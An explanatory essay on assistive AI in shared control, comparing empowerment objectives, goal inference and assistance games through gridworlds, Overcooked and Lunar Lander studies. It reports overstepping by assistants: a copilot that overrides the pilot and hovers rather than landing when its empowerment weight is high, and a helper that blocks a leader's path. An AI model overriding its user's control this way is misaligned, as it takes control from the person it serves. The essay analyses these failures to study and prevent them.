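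With empowerment, people needed about 20% more steps from the corner and 87% more from the centre than with goal inference on a correct short list. From the centre, they also took two and a half times as many steps as with the oracle. An assistant that doesn't know the goal may open the wrong side first, and the person then has to walk round. The comparison with the long list is harder to interpret, because its mean of 2.27 steps covers only the half of the trials that succeeded, and those may well have had easier goals.

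Whether empowerment or goal inference does better on average depends on how many steps a failure counts as. If it counts as the full 1,000, goal inference has to fail in fewer than about one trial in 450 to beat empowerment in the centre. But that cut-off is arbitrary, and a real person would complain, walk off or point at the block long before 1,000 steps. If a failure counts as only 20 steps, goal inference does better as long as it fails in less than about 13% of trials.

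The gridworld also suits empowerment unusually well. A trapped person needs a gap between the blocks whatever their goal is, so widening their options and helping them finish are nearly the same thing. Once the gap exists, the person can walk to the goal without the assistant's cooperation. A pilot who shares one set of thrusters with a copilot needs its cooperation to land, which is why the same method produced a lander that hovered.

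### Counting another agent's choices

AvE needs a simulator in which the assistant can try out trajectories, and there isn't one for most of everyday life. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) looked for a measure that an assistant could learn by watching. In their set-up, a leader pursues a goal, and a helper that receives no information about the goal tries to give the leader more choice.

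They define choice in three ways. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader might be in n steps from now, given how it usually behaves. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of that future state, so it also reflects how likely each state is. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is much easier to compute. The first two measures hold the helper's actions fixed, because the helper is part of the world and could otherwise raise the entropy of the future state just by moving at random.

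Entropic choice is close to empowerment but not identical. If the wiring failed in the earlier example of the lift with two buttons, and the lift went up or down at random, the person's future floor would still have an entropy of 1 bit. Entropic choice would therefore be 1 bit, but empowerment would be zero because the buttons would do nothing. Without randomness, entropic choice equals the information that the leader's actions carry when it behaves as usual.

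To argue that more choice helps a leader whose goal is unknown, Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on a theorem by Turner and colleagues about agents that pursue their goals optimally. Suppose an agent has to pick one of two branches, and the futures in the smaller branch match some of those in the larger one. Then under most ways of assigning rewards to states, an optimal agent is more likely to pick the larger branch. The theorem is about goals in general, so it doesn't guarantee that more choice helps any particular leader. A leader who wants something found only in the smaller branch is worse off with an assistant that favors the larger branch than with no assistant.

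Two small grids show how trying to widen the leader's options can help or hinder it. In the first, a door separates the leader from an apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper learned to stand there as long as it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In the second, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end corridor. The leader needs no help, but the helper can block the entrance. With a short horizon and a high weight on the future, the helper did block it, keeping the leader out of a region where it would have had few choices. With a long horizon, the helper stayed out of the way. The horizon has the same effect in the corridor with five cells.

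Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the AvE code on both grids, with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 steps and left the corridor free only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked on both grids. They suspect that the code's measure of the person's options includes some of the helper's own. The test is not neutral, since they were comparing a rival method with their own and left its other settings unchanged, but it does show that a designer who wants to maximise the person's options still has to choose a horizon, and that the choice matters. A goal-inferring assistant doesn't need that number, but it does need a list of possible goals.

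The larger experiments used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. The helper was rewarded for the leader's immediate choice, not for apples. The leader still collected about as many apples as it did with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded a leader from three pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers had trained on immediate choice than when they had trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues say this is probably because the choice score changes at every step, while the leader's reward mostly changes only when a pursuer catches the leader. If so, the improvement came from more frequent feedback rather than a better objective.

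They also tried a game without spatial movement. The helper receives one unit each of three resources and divides them between two consumers with different tastes. When it divided them at random, about 34% of attempts to consume something failed. The failure rate was 8% with a helper trained on the consumers' actual preferences and between 7% and 8% with the various choice measures.

The leaders in all of these experiments were programs. In the foraging and tag games, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the choice score directly from the leader's policy, so those two results show that the objective can work, but not that an assistant could estimate the score by watching the leader.

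Immediate choice is also an odd measure for an assistant that works with people, because it is lowest for a person who has made up their mind. A leader that picks among five actions with equal probability has 2.32 bits of immediate choice. A leader that takes one action 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has 0.32 bits. The second leader may have just as many paths open and score lower only because it knows which one it wants.

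### The influence of the actions a person actually takes

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, also measure what people do rather than what they could do, but they keep the link between actions and results that entropic choice drops. Their assistant maximises what they call effective empowerment:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the current state, and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead that time tends to be (about ten steps on average if γ is 0.9). I is the mutual information between the action and the later state. Effective empowerment measures this information for the person's actual behaviour alongside this assistant, while ordinary empowerment takes its maximum over all possible ways of acting.

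For example, suppose someone could go through any of four doors but only ever uses two of them, equally often. Their ordinary empowerment is 2 bits and their effective empowerment is 1 bit. Locking the other two doors lowers their ordinary empowerment to 1 bit but doesn't change their effective empowerment. An assistant trained on effective empowerment therefore wastes no effort on options the person ignores. But it also has no reason to protect an option they have never used but may want next year, even though such options account for much of option value.

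The practical advantage is that the assistant can estimate the quantity from experience, without a simulator. It learns to tell which later states really followed from a given situation and which came from elsewhere in the data. It does this once with the person's action as an input and once without. The difference between the two scores approximates

log [P(later state | current state, person's action) ÷ P(later state | current state)]

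and this becomes the assistant's reward. If the person's action leads to some state half the time, and that state would follow only 10% of the time on average, reaching it is worth log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the state was coming anyway, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. Actions that make no difference to the future thus earn the assistant nothing, even if the future is a good one.

#### What the theorem guarantees

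If people have goals after all, does this objective help them to reach those goals? Myers and colleagues prove a lower bound, which they believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward:

J ≥ (e ÷ β) × √E

J is the person's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals they might have. β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones, and e is Euler's number, about 2.718. If β equals e, raising effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.16 raises the guaranteed average reward from 0.2 to 0.4.

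The proof has two main steps. First, the direct effects of a single action fade over a very long horizon, so the action carries information about the distant future only through the reward the person is pursuing, which shapes everything they do later. Actions therefore can't carry more information about the distant future than they do about the person's reward. Second, actions reveal that reward only to the extent that they differ from random ones, and under the theorem's model of people, actions that differ a lot from random ones must also earn a high reward. The proof is curious for a method that doesn't infer rewards, because the guarantee depends on the person's actions being informative about their reward.

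The bound holds under four conditions:

- The person is noisily rational, which is the same exponential rule that goal inference often assumes.
- Their reward is equally likely to favour any state over any other.
- Every state can still come about later, whatever the current one.
- The horizon is long enough, that is, γ is close enough to 1.

The second condition is the hardest to accept in shared control. It assumes that a pilot is no more likely to want to land than to stay at some arbitrary spot in mid-air. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions of rewards would need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. But that correction requires information about people's goals, which the approach was supposed to do without. The third condition excludes steps that can't be undone, unless the world resets after each episode to a state that could be any state.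 Keeping options open conflicts most sharply with helping a person finish when a step is irreversible, so the theorem is of little use in the hardest cases.

The guarantee is also an average over goals, so a person with a particular goal may still lose out. For the same effective empowerment, the guarantee is weaker for people who choose well than for people who choose erratically, because β is in the denominator.

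#### Gridworld and kitchen

Myers and colleagues first tested their assistant in the block-moving gridworld and in harder versions with more blocks. With the original two blocks, it learned more slowly than AvE but ended up about as good. With five, seven and ten blocks, it earned clearly higher rewards, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The goal-inference baseline and another method that infers rewards also failed on all but the easiest version. In a separate test, an assistant that maximised only the immediate gain in empowerment did far worse than one that planned ahead.

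They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together in a shared kitchen. The person was again simulated, this time by a program trained to imitate human play. The assistant worked from image-like input and had to move ingredients and dishes. The table gives average rewards in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
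|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in every layout, but its rivals were weak. Reward inference was barely better than the random assistant in one layout, about equal to it in another and much worse in the cramped room, so we can't tell much from the table about how effective empowerment would compare with goal inference that works. Effective empowerment beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%, a smaller gain than the comparison with AvE suggests.

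No real people took part. Myers and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the assistant's need to observe the person's actions and to learn by trial and error alongside them. Hundreds of clumsy practice rounds don't bother a simulated cook, but they might bother a real one. Myers and colleagues say the main risk is that empowerment may conflict with a goal that narrows a person's other options.

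One episode from the Coordination Ring layout shows how such an assistant behaves. One pot was nearly full and the other was empty. The assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in the empty pot, then added another to the same pot. This increased the effect of the partner's choice, which the objective rewards. An assistant trained to get dishes out quickly would probably have topped up the nearly full pot.

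## The case for letting doubt about the goal decide

An assistant that maximises a person's expected success will keep their options open when that helps, even if its reward doesn't include a term for them. When it is unsure what the person wants and a wrong step would be hard to undo, waiting until it knows more is often the best way to reach the goal. Once it knows enough, waiting no longer helps, so it finishes the job.

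If an assistant already picks the plan with the highest expected success, adding a separate bonus for keeping options open will either leave expected success unchanged or make the assistant switch to a plan with lower expected success. So the bonus can't help, provided that the assistant's probabilities are right and it plans well enough to use them, which is a lot to assume.

### Wild valleys and menus

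Economists worked this out for land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) considered irreversible development when nobody yet knows how much people will value the land left wild.

Suppose damming a valley now is worth 5, and the untouched valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth 8 or 0. The untouched valley is worth 4 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. But suppose the planner can learn the valley's worth by waiting a year, and a dam built then is worth only 4. The planner can then keep the valley if it is worth 8 and build the dam if it is worth 0, for an average of 6.

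Quasi-option value is the value of what one can learn by not committing. A planner who waited a year and learned nothing could expect only 4, with or without the dam, so the prospect of learning is worth 2 (6 − 4). Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the option value in investment theory, which is the net gain from waiting (here 6 − 5 = 1).

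The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three ingredients in the value of keeping options open: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. All three matter in shared control too. If the assistant can easily undo a wrong move, it may as well act, and if the pilot has let go of the keys, an assistant that waits may learn nothing. Most of an assistant's steps are only partial commitments, such as moving the arm a little closer to one cup. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some of the results for all-or-nothing choices need changing when development can come in any amount.

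Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, approached options from another direction. He studied choices between sets of items, from which a person will later pick one. Someone with a preference for flexibility likes a set at least as much as any part of it. The economist Sadowski writes Kreps's result as

V(A) = Σ π(s) × max uₛ(x)

A is the menu, s is a taste the person might have later, π(s) is its probability, and uₛ(x) is how much they would then like item x. The maximum is over the items on the menu, so each possible taste contributes the value of the item the person would then like most.

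Suppose a person will want coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4. The drink they want is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 4. A menu with only coffee is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, one with only tea is worth 6.4, and one with both is worth 10. Adding salt water leaves the value at 10, because the person will never prefer it. But empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, because the person could bring about three distinguishable outcomes instead of two. People who hold this view would say that the increase doesn't measure anything the person wants.

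More options can even make a menu worse. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) extended Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, as a dieter might prefer a menu without cake. They also showed that a person's choices between menus determine almost uniquely the set of future tastes that person allows for, which was not the case in Kreps's model.

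### Assistance games and the unfinished pie

Assistance games apply the same reasoning to two agents. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines them as games in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that the assistant doesn't fully know at the start. The assistant has a probability distribution over the possible reward functions, and the person's behaviour is evidence about which one is true. Fern and colleagues called such problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) called them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

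The assistant's score depends on the true reward, so learning what the person wants is useful to it, but only as a way to earn more of that reward. Unlike an assistant that uses hindsight optimisation, it will pause, watch or ask when what it learns is likely to improve what it does next.

Shah and colleagues explained the benefit with an example in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot has no good way to guess. But all three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make that first and ask Alice which filling she wants when she comes home.

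A robot that first estimates the reward and then acts on a fixed estimate can't form this plan. It can only guess a filling or put off the whole job until it has an answer. The better plan includes a step that depends on what the robot learns halfway through, so one planner has to handle both the learning and the baking.

A robot in an assistance game asks Alice a question only if some answer would change its plans. It asks about the pie filling, but not what colour she would paint her house, which a robot whose first job is to learn all her preferences might ask. It can also learn without asking. If Alice starts to collect ingredients for a pie, the robot can infer what she is doing and fetch the mixing bowl.

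The robot keeps three fillings available because it doesn't yet know which one Alice wants, and it drops the other two as soon as she answers. Its reward has no term for the number of fillings available.

### When waiting pays

Suppose there are two candidate goals. The right one is worth 10, a wrong choice is irreversible and worth 0, and waiting one step reveals the goal but reduces the payoff by 1. If the likelier goal has probability p, committing to it yields 10p on average, while waiting yields 10 − 1 = 9. Waiting is therefore better only when p is below 0.9. At p = 0.6 it yields 3 more than committing, and at p = 0.95 it yields 0.5 less.

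One step of waiting rarely reveals that much. Suppose it produces only a hint, such as a nudge of the joystick, that points to the right goal with probability q. The hint is useful only if q is above p, because otherwise the assistant would stick with the likelier goal regardless. When q is above p, the assistant follows the hint and is right with probability q. Waiting then yields 10q − 1, which beats 10p only if q is more than 0.1 above p.

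The wait might instead reveal the person's goal with probability r and otherwise reveal nothing, for example because the person may or may not press a key. Waiting then yields 10 × [r + (1 − r)p] − 1 and is worthwhile only when p is below 1 − 1/(10r).

| What one step of waiting brings | Waiting pays while p is below |
|---|---|
| The goal, for certain | 0.9 |
| A hint that is right 90% of the time | 0.8 |
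| A hint that is right 80% of the time | 0.7 |
| A hint that is right 60% of the time | Never |
| The goal half the time, otherwise nothing | 0.8 |
| The goal 20% of the time, otherwise nothing | Never |

("Never" because the likelier of two goals always has a probability of at least 0.5. The table also assumes that the assistant acts after one step. If waiting is cheap, a series of hints can be worth having even when no single hint is.)

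Whether to commit also depends on how much is lost by a mistake. If the assistant can undo a wrong choice for 3 points, committing yields 10p + 7(1 − p), and waiting is better only while p is below two thirds. While there is still work that serves every goal, such as the pie crust, the robot loses nothing by leaving the choice open, so it should leave the filling alone unless it is certain.

So the assistant becomes more or less cautious as the stakes and the evidence change. The designer has to supply the payoffs, the list of goals and a model of how people act, but doesn't have to choose a weight for keeping options open.

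### Sure of the wrong goal

All of these thresholds use the assistant's own probabilities, which add up to one over the goals on its list. Suppose a robot arm's list has only a canteen and a block, but the person wants a spoon. Each of the person's moves would have a probability of 0.02 if they wanted the canteen and 0.01 if they wanted the block. Neither goal explains the moves well, but the canteen explains each one twice as well as the block. If the two goals started out equally likely, then after ten moves the canteen is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as the block, and its probability is about 99.9%.

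The assistant now estimates that knowing the goal for certain would add about 0.01 to its expected payoff, while finding out would subtract 1. So it commits to the canteen, and the person gets nothing. More moves of the same kind would only have made it more confident.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, saw this happen when they gave a simulated robot arm a path that led straight to a goal missing from its list. The robot's belief in one of the listed goals quickly went to 1, and a rule that set the amount of help by that belief would have left the user with no control.

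Kreps's formula has the same gap. If the sum omits a future taste, an item that only this taste would favour adds nothing to the menu's value. Making the crust is safe only if Alice wants one of the three pies on the kitchen robot's list. The robot would have no reason to save the flour in case she wanted bread, because bread is not on the list.

Du and colleagues object, in support of the rival view, that there may be a great many potential goals, or no good way to list them. The short argument against a bonus for options depends on correct probabilities. When the probabilities are wrong, a bonus can raise the true chance of success while lowering the chance that the assistant calculates. In Du and colleagues' gridworld, the person whose goal lay under a block would have benefited in this way.

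### Longer lists

A designer could give the assistant more candidate goals. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work on assistance games mostly used small gridworlds with about ten or fewer possible reward settings, whereas the paper's own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. No program can check that many one by one, so the method has to use structure that the goals share.

Fast methods are also limited in how well they can do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds and both learn. Its algorithms approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a worst-case result, and everyday tasks may be much easier, but it does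 mean that real assistants can only approximate the ideal of maximising expected success.

A long list isn't enough by itself either, as the gridworld trials with every cell as a candidate showed.

A simpler addition is a single candidate called "something else". Suppose it starts with a probability of 1%, the canteen and the block share the rest equally, and it gives each of 20 possible moves a probability of 0.05. After the same ten moves, its probability is about 99.5%. This is reason for the assistant to stop pushing towards the canteen, but it doesn't show what the assistant should do instead.

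A robot can infer some of what the list lacks from its surroundings. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah points out that people have usually been acting in a place before the robot arrives. If a vase is intact in a busy room, people have probably taken care not to break it. Shah found this evidence especially useful for identifying what a robot should leave unchanged, which people tend to forget to specify. A robot that relies on this evidence alone is too inclined to preserve the status quo, so he recommends using it to form a starting belief that later interaction can revise.

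### Better models of people

The trouble may also come from the robot's model of how people act. *I Know What You Meant* (2021) points out that robots learning from demonstrations usually assume the user could have shown them anything. Someone with limited movement may only be able to demonstrate a rough version of what they want, and the robot then learns the rough version. The paper proposes that the robot account for what the user could not have shown it.

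*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) also treats the person's biases as unknown. The assistant keeps probabilities over both biases and rewards, and takes into account that it will learn more about them.

This approach is limited by how much an assistant can infer about a person's goal from their behaviour. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020), Rohin Shah agreed that behaviour alone can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal perfectly from someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. Every method therefore has to assume something about how people err. The more kinds of error the assistant allows for, the less it can learn about the goal from each action, and the longer it has to wait.

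People may not know their own goal yet, either. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a person who repeatedly chooses among several levers and learns from the payoffs which is best. The robot sees the choices but not the payoffs. People who do better alone don't always do better with the robot's help, because a strategy that earns less alone can show the robot more clearly what the person has learned. An assistant that assumed the person knew the best lever from the start would read too much into the early choices.

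### Noticing that nothing fits

Zurek and colleagues let the robot check whether any goal on its list explains the person's input well. They take the detour measure from policy blending and estimate a separate confidence β for each goal:

β = (number of steps × dimensions of each action) ÷ (2 × cost of the detour)

(Their version adds a constant to the detour cost.) The person gets 1/β of the control, or all of it if β is below 1. Suppose the person has made 20 three-dimensional steps. If the detour cost for the likeliest goal is 10, β is 3, and the person keeps a third of the control. If it is 60, β is 0.5, and the person has full control. Confidence in a goal can't rise merely because the other goals fit even worse, as it does under Bayes' rule.

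Eleven people tried the method with a simulated arm that they steered by keyboard. When the goal was on the list, it worked about as well as ordinary policy blending and better than no assistance. When the goal was missing, or the task was a new skill (pouring from a cup), people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with blending. They did about as well as with no assistance, as one would expect when the robot hands control back to the person.

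Blending made motion in the pouring task more economical, but apparently because it forced people to the wrong place, where they never got to pour.

Participants then gave five demonstrations of each new task, and the robot added what it learned to its list. For the new goal, this reduced key presses but didn't make the path more accurate. It helped more with pouring. On both tasks, participants rated the assistance well only after the robot had learned from the demonstrations. Before that, they gave the robot that handed back control poor ratings too.

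The study was small, and most participants had a technical background. Zurek and colleagues also acknowledge that a very unsteady user with a familiar goal can look like someone doing something new, which is a harder problem. A poor fit may mean that the list of goals is incomplete or that the person's input is noisy. If the list is incomplete, the robot should let go, but an unsteady user needs more help and may be the person the assistant was built for. "Something else" has the same weakness, because shaky input also looks like random moves.

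More recent systems combine these replies. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) describes one, SARI, that learns from repeated use and returns control when the user attempts an unfamiliar task. Another, VOSA, finds possible targets during operation with a camera on the robot's hand, so it relies less on a predefined list. A third, CASPER, uses a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) to guess what the user intends, and asks the user to confirm before it acts.

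The same paper points out that a system can predict goals accurately and still assign the wrong confidence to its predictions. In the earlier calculation, suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time but is 95% confident. It calculates an expected 9.5 from committing and 9 from waiting, so it commits, but it gets 8 on average.

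## Why an assistant that values options can hover and never land

Lunar Lander is a hard case for an assistant that values options, because landing ends the round and leaves the pilot with nothing more to do. Du and colleagues tested empowerment with real people in this game and found that a small amount helped the pilots. The copilot got stuck hovering only when its reward gave empowerment too much weight.

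### A small bonus for control

Reddy and colleagues' copilot has to learn from rewards what the pilot's key presses imply about the landing site. Du and colleagues considered this very difficult. They expected a bonus for empowerment to produce a useful copilot faster, because a stable craft is easier to fly to any site.

Du and colleagues' copilot receives the usual readings of the lander's state and the pilot's last 20 actions, but not the position of the flags. Its reward still depends on landing between the flags, and the pilot's actions contain hints about where they are. A reviewer of the paper said this looked like a mixture of help towards a goal and help that ignores goals. Du and colleagues agreed that the copilot would try to infer the landing site implicitly, and said it needs the landing reward because empowerment alone can fail.

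Du and colleagues tried empowerment weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001. They trained copilots for 500 rounds with each of four simulated pilots. The laggy, noisy and sensor pilots are much the same as those in Reddy and colleagues' study, and the fourth does nothing. Each copilot then flew 100 test rounds with every pilot, and the whole experiment was repeated with ten random seeds. The table gives each pilot's rate of successful landings with the copilot that suited it best.

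| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without empowerment | Copilot with empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The noisy pilot gained the most from the empowerment bonus. The ordinary copilot made this pilot slightly worse, while the copilot with the bonus nearly tripled the pilot's success rate. The laggy pilot gained nothing from the bonus. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of empowerment a little, since the ordinary copilot had no weight to tune.

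### Twenty people and two copilots

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played the game. After 25 practice rounds, each flew 50 rounds with a copilot that had the bonus and 50 with one that didn't. Du and colleagues varied the order and didn't tell participants how the copilots differed. Both copilots had already trained for 500 rounds with the laggy pilot, and they kept learning while the person played.

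Participants landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, or about 8 and 16 landings out of 50. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001), but the comparison doesn't show how much either copilot improved on a person flying alone. One reviewer doubted that 50 rounds were enough for a copilot to learn anything from its human partner. If they weren't, the study mostly tested copilots trained for the laggy pilot, and the bonus helped people even though it had not helped that pilot.

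Participants also rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). With seven independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is about a 30% chance that at least one shows a difference where none exists. Du and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

| Statement | With empowerment | Without | p | Corrected p |
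|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had enough control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| It gave too little help | 3.0 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| It gave too much help | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| It got better over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| It made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
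| It improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

The only difference that remains significant after the correction is that participants thought the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. The largest gap in the table, 1.1 points for control over the lander, is not significant, although control is what the bonus is supposed to increase. With 20 participants and a strict correction, the survey could easily miss a real difference, so it doesn't show that control stayed the same.

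When asked directly, participants leaned towards the empowerment copilot, with a mean of 4.9 on the same scale. The most common answer was 7, but the standard deviation was 2, so some participants must have disagreed.

Participants' comments help explain these results. The empowerment copilot kept the craft steady and slowed it down but took away some of their control over the left and right thrusters, and most people could work with that. The ordinary copilot stabilised the craft less consistently and sometimes took over and flew away from the site. The steadying behaviour came from the empowerment bonus, whereas earlier systems used hand-made rules for it, such as virtual barriers. Even with the bonus at the small weight that worked best, participants on average rated the empowerment copilot, like the ordinary one, above the midpoint of 4 for overriding useful commands.

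### The copilot that would not land

Du and colleagues report that the copilot concentrates more on stabilising the craft as the weight goes up. When the weight is too high, the copilot tends to override the pilot and only hover. They don't give the weight at which this starts or how often it happens. Another reviewer had asked for a fuller account of the weight, because a bad value could harm the person's performance.

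A third reviewer saw the problem in the formula and asked whether the variance bonus rewards the copilot for preventing the landing. Close to the landing site, more of the simulated trajectories end there, so their final positions vary less and the bonus shrinks. Du and colleagues agreed that a copilot can prevent landing when empowerment dominates its reward.

They added a second case, a goal inside a tunnel, when the remaining reviewer asked about harder environments. The reviewer had noticed that in both of their tasks, being able to reach more states directly improved the chance of reaching the goal. This isn't true in a tunnel, where a person can reach fewer places than on open ground, and the fewest at the closed end. An assistant that scored only empowerment would therefore score highest by keeping the person outside.

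The tunnel is a milder case than the landing in two ways. Someone who walks into a tunnel can usually walk out again, so they lose options only while they are inside. The assistant would also have to do something conspicuous to keep them out, such as blocking the entrance, as Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper did with a dead-end corridor, whereas a copilot that shares the thrusters can prevent a landing just by continuing to fire them.

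### How much weight is too much

A simplified example, which does not come from Du and colleagues, shows why the change can be so abrupt. Suppose every step in the air earns the copilot c × E points, where c is the empowerment weight and E is the pilot's empowerment, which is the same everywhere in the air. A landing earns R points and ends the round. Later rewards shrink by a discount factor g at each step. A copilot that hovers for ever then collects

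cE + g × cE + g² × cE + … = cE ÷ (1 − g)

and hovering beats landing at once when this exceeds R. Take R = 100, which is what the standard game pays for a safe landing, with g = 0.99 and E = 5 bits, or 32 distinguishable outcomes. Hovering is then worth 500c, so it beats landing when c is above 0.2.

One might expect a copilot right above the landing site to finish the job anyway, since the reward is so close. But the distance doesn't matter. A copilot that lands in n steps collects the same bonus on the way down as one that hovers, so the two plans differ only in what follows:

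hovering − landing = gⁿ × [cE ÷ (1 − g) − R]

The factor gⁿ shrinks the difference when the site is far away but never changes its sign. With c = 0.3, hovering for ever is worth 150 points. Landing now is worth 100, landing after 50 steps about 120 and landing after 100 steps about 132, so delaying a little longer always raises the total. With c = 0.1, the same delays reduce the total from 100 to 80 and then 68, so the copilot should land as soon as it can. Landing after an intermediate delay is never best, so a slightly higher weight can switch the copilot from helpfully landing at once to never landing.

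The copilot doesn't have to give much weight to the distant future to keep hovering, either. At 50 frames a second, 63% of the value of hovering forever comes from the first two seconds.

The threshold of 0.2 isn't comparable with 0.001, the best weight in the experiments. Du and colleagues multiplied their weight by a variance of positions, so its value depends on the units of length. Their bonus also changed from place to place.

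In this example, the copilot flies alone. A pilot who wants to land may or may not get their way, depending on how the two share control. Suppose the craft is about to touch down and the copilot applies the rule of Reddy and colleagues with a tolerance of 0.6. Hovering is worth 500c, landing 100 and crashing −100. The pilot's choice to land is 200 points above the worst action, and the rule accepts it if

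200 ≥ 0.4 × (500c + 100)

which holds up to c = 0.8. With a weight between 0.2 and 0.8, the copilot would hover if nobody stopped it but would let a determined pilot land. Above 0.8 it overrides the pilot.

### Clocks, penalties and life after landing

Changing one assumption at a time shows which remedies would work in the example.

| Change to the example | Hovering beats landing when c is above |
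|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| A discount factor of 0.999 | 0.02 |
| A cost of 1 point for every step in the air | 0.4 |
| A penalty of 100 for running out of time after 1,000 steps | 0.2 |
| Landing attempts that succeed 60% of the time and otherwise cost 100 | 0.04 |
| 4 bits of empowerment that continue after landing | 1 |
| 5 or more bits that continue after landing | Never |

Adding a time limit barely changes the comparison between landing and hovering. With 1,000 steps to go, the discount factor shrinks a 100-point penalty for running out of time to 0.004 points. If c is 0.3, the penalty would have to exceed a million points for landing immediately to score higher than hovering until time runs out.

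The penalty grows as the end approaches, and with ten steps left it counts as 90 points. A copilot that received the remaining time as an input would therefore hover until the last moment and then land, collecting both the bonus and the landing reward. Du and colleagues' copilot didn't have that input, so it couldn't have timed such a landing. Their game already gave a negative reward for exceeding the time limit, but the copilot still hovered when the weight was too high.

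Penalizing each step in the air works better, because the penalty applies at the same time as the bonus. A penalty of 1 point per step doubles the threshold. A penalty equal to cE removes the incentive to hover, but it also cancels the bonus for being in the air, so only differences in empowerment between positions would still count.

When landing is terminal, a higher discount factor makes the copilot hover at a lower weight on options, because the future points it would lose by landing add up to more. Looking further ahead removed the conflict in the five-cell corridor, but that change was to the horizon, which sets how far ahead the assistant looks when it counts the pilot's options. The discount factor sets how long it expects to collect points for those options.

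The most direct fix is to go on counting after the landing. Someone who has landed can refuel, take off again or get out and walk. If they have E′ bits from then on, landing is worth R + cE′ ÷ (1 − g), and hovering wins only when

c × (E − E′) ÷ (1 − g) > R

With 4 bits on the ground, hovering would win only if c exceeded 1. With 5 bits or more, landing wins at any weight. On this account, the copilot hovers partly because the game stops at touchdown, whereas a real pilot's life goes on. But the designer then has to supply E′, because a lander simulator doesn't model what the pilot does next. A designer who gives a safe landing a high E′ and a crash a low one also builds in a judgement about which endings are good, which is close to specifying a goal.

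Uncertainty about the landing has the opposite effect. If an attempt gains 100 points with probability p and otherwise loses 100, its expected value is 100 × (2p − 1). At p = 0.6 that is 20 points, so a fifth of the original weight is enough to keep the copilot in the air. Below p = 0.5 the expected value is negative, and hovering scores higher even when c is zero.

### Floating without a bonus for options

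A copilot that can't see the landing site is often in this position. When Reddy and colleagues let such a copilot fly without a pilot, about 82% of rounds ended in neither a success nor a crash. Some of those rounds may have ended in gentle landings in the wrong place, and the copilot's reward had no term for empowerment.

Copilots can also float without any rewards during training. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, trained one with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Such a network learns to remove noise from examples. Here the examples are the actions of an expert program that landed at many different sites, with the site deleted from the records. To correct a pilot's action, the copilot first blurs it with random noise:

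blurred action = √a × pilot's action + √(1 − a) × noise

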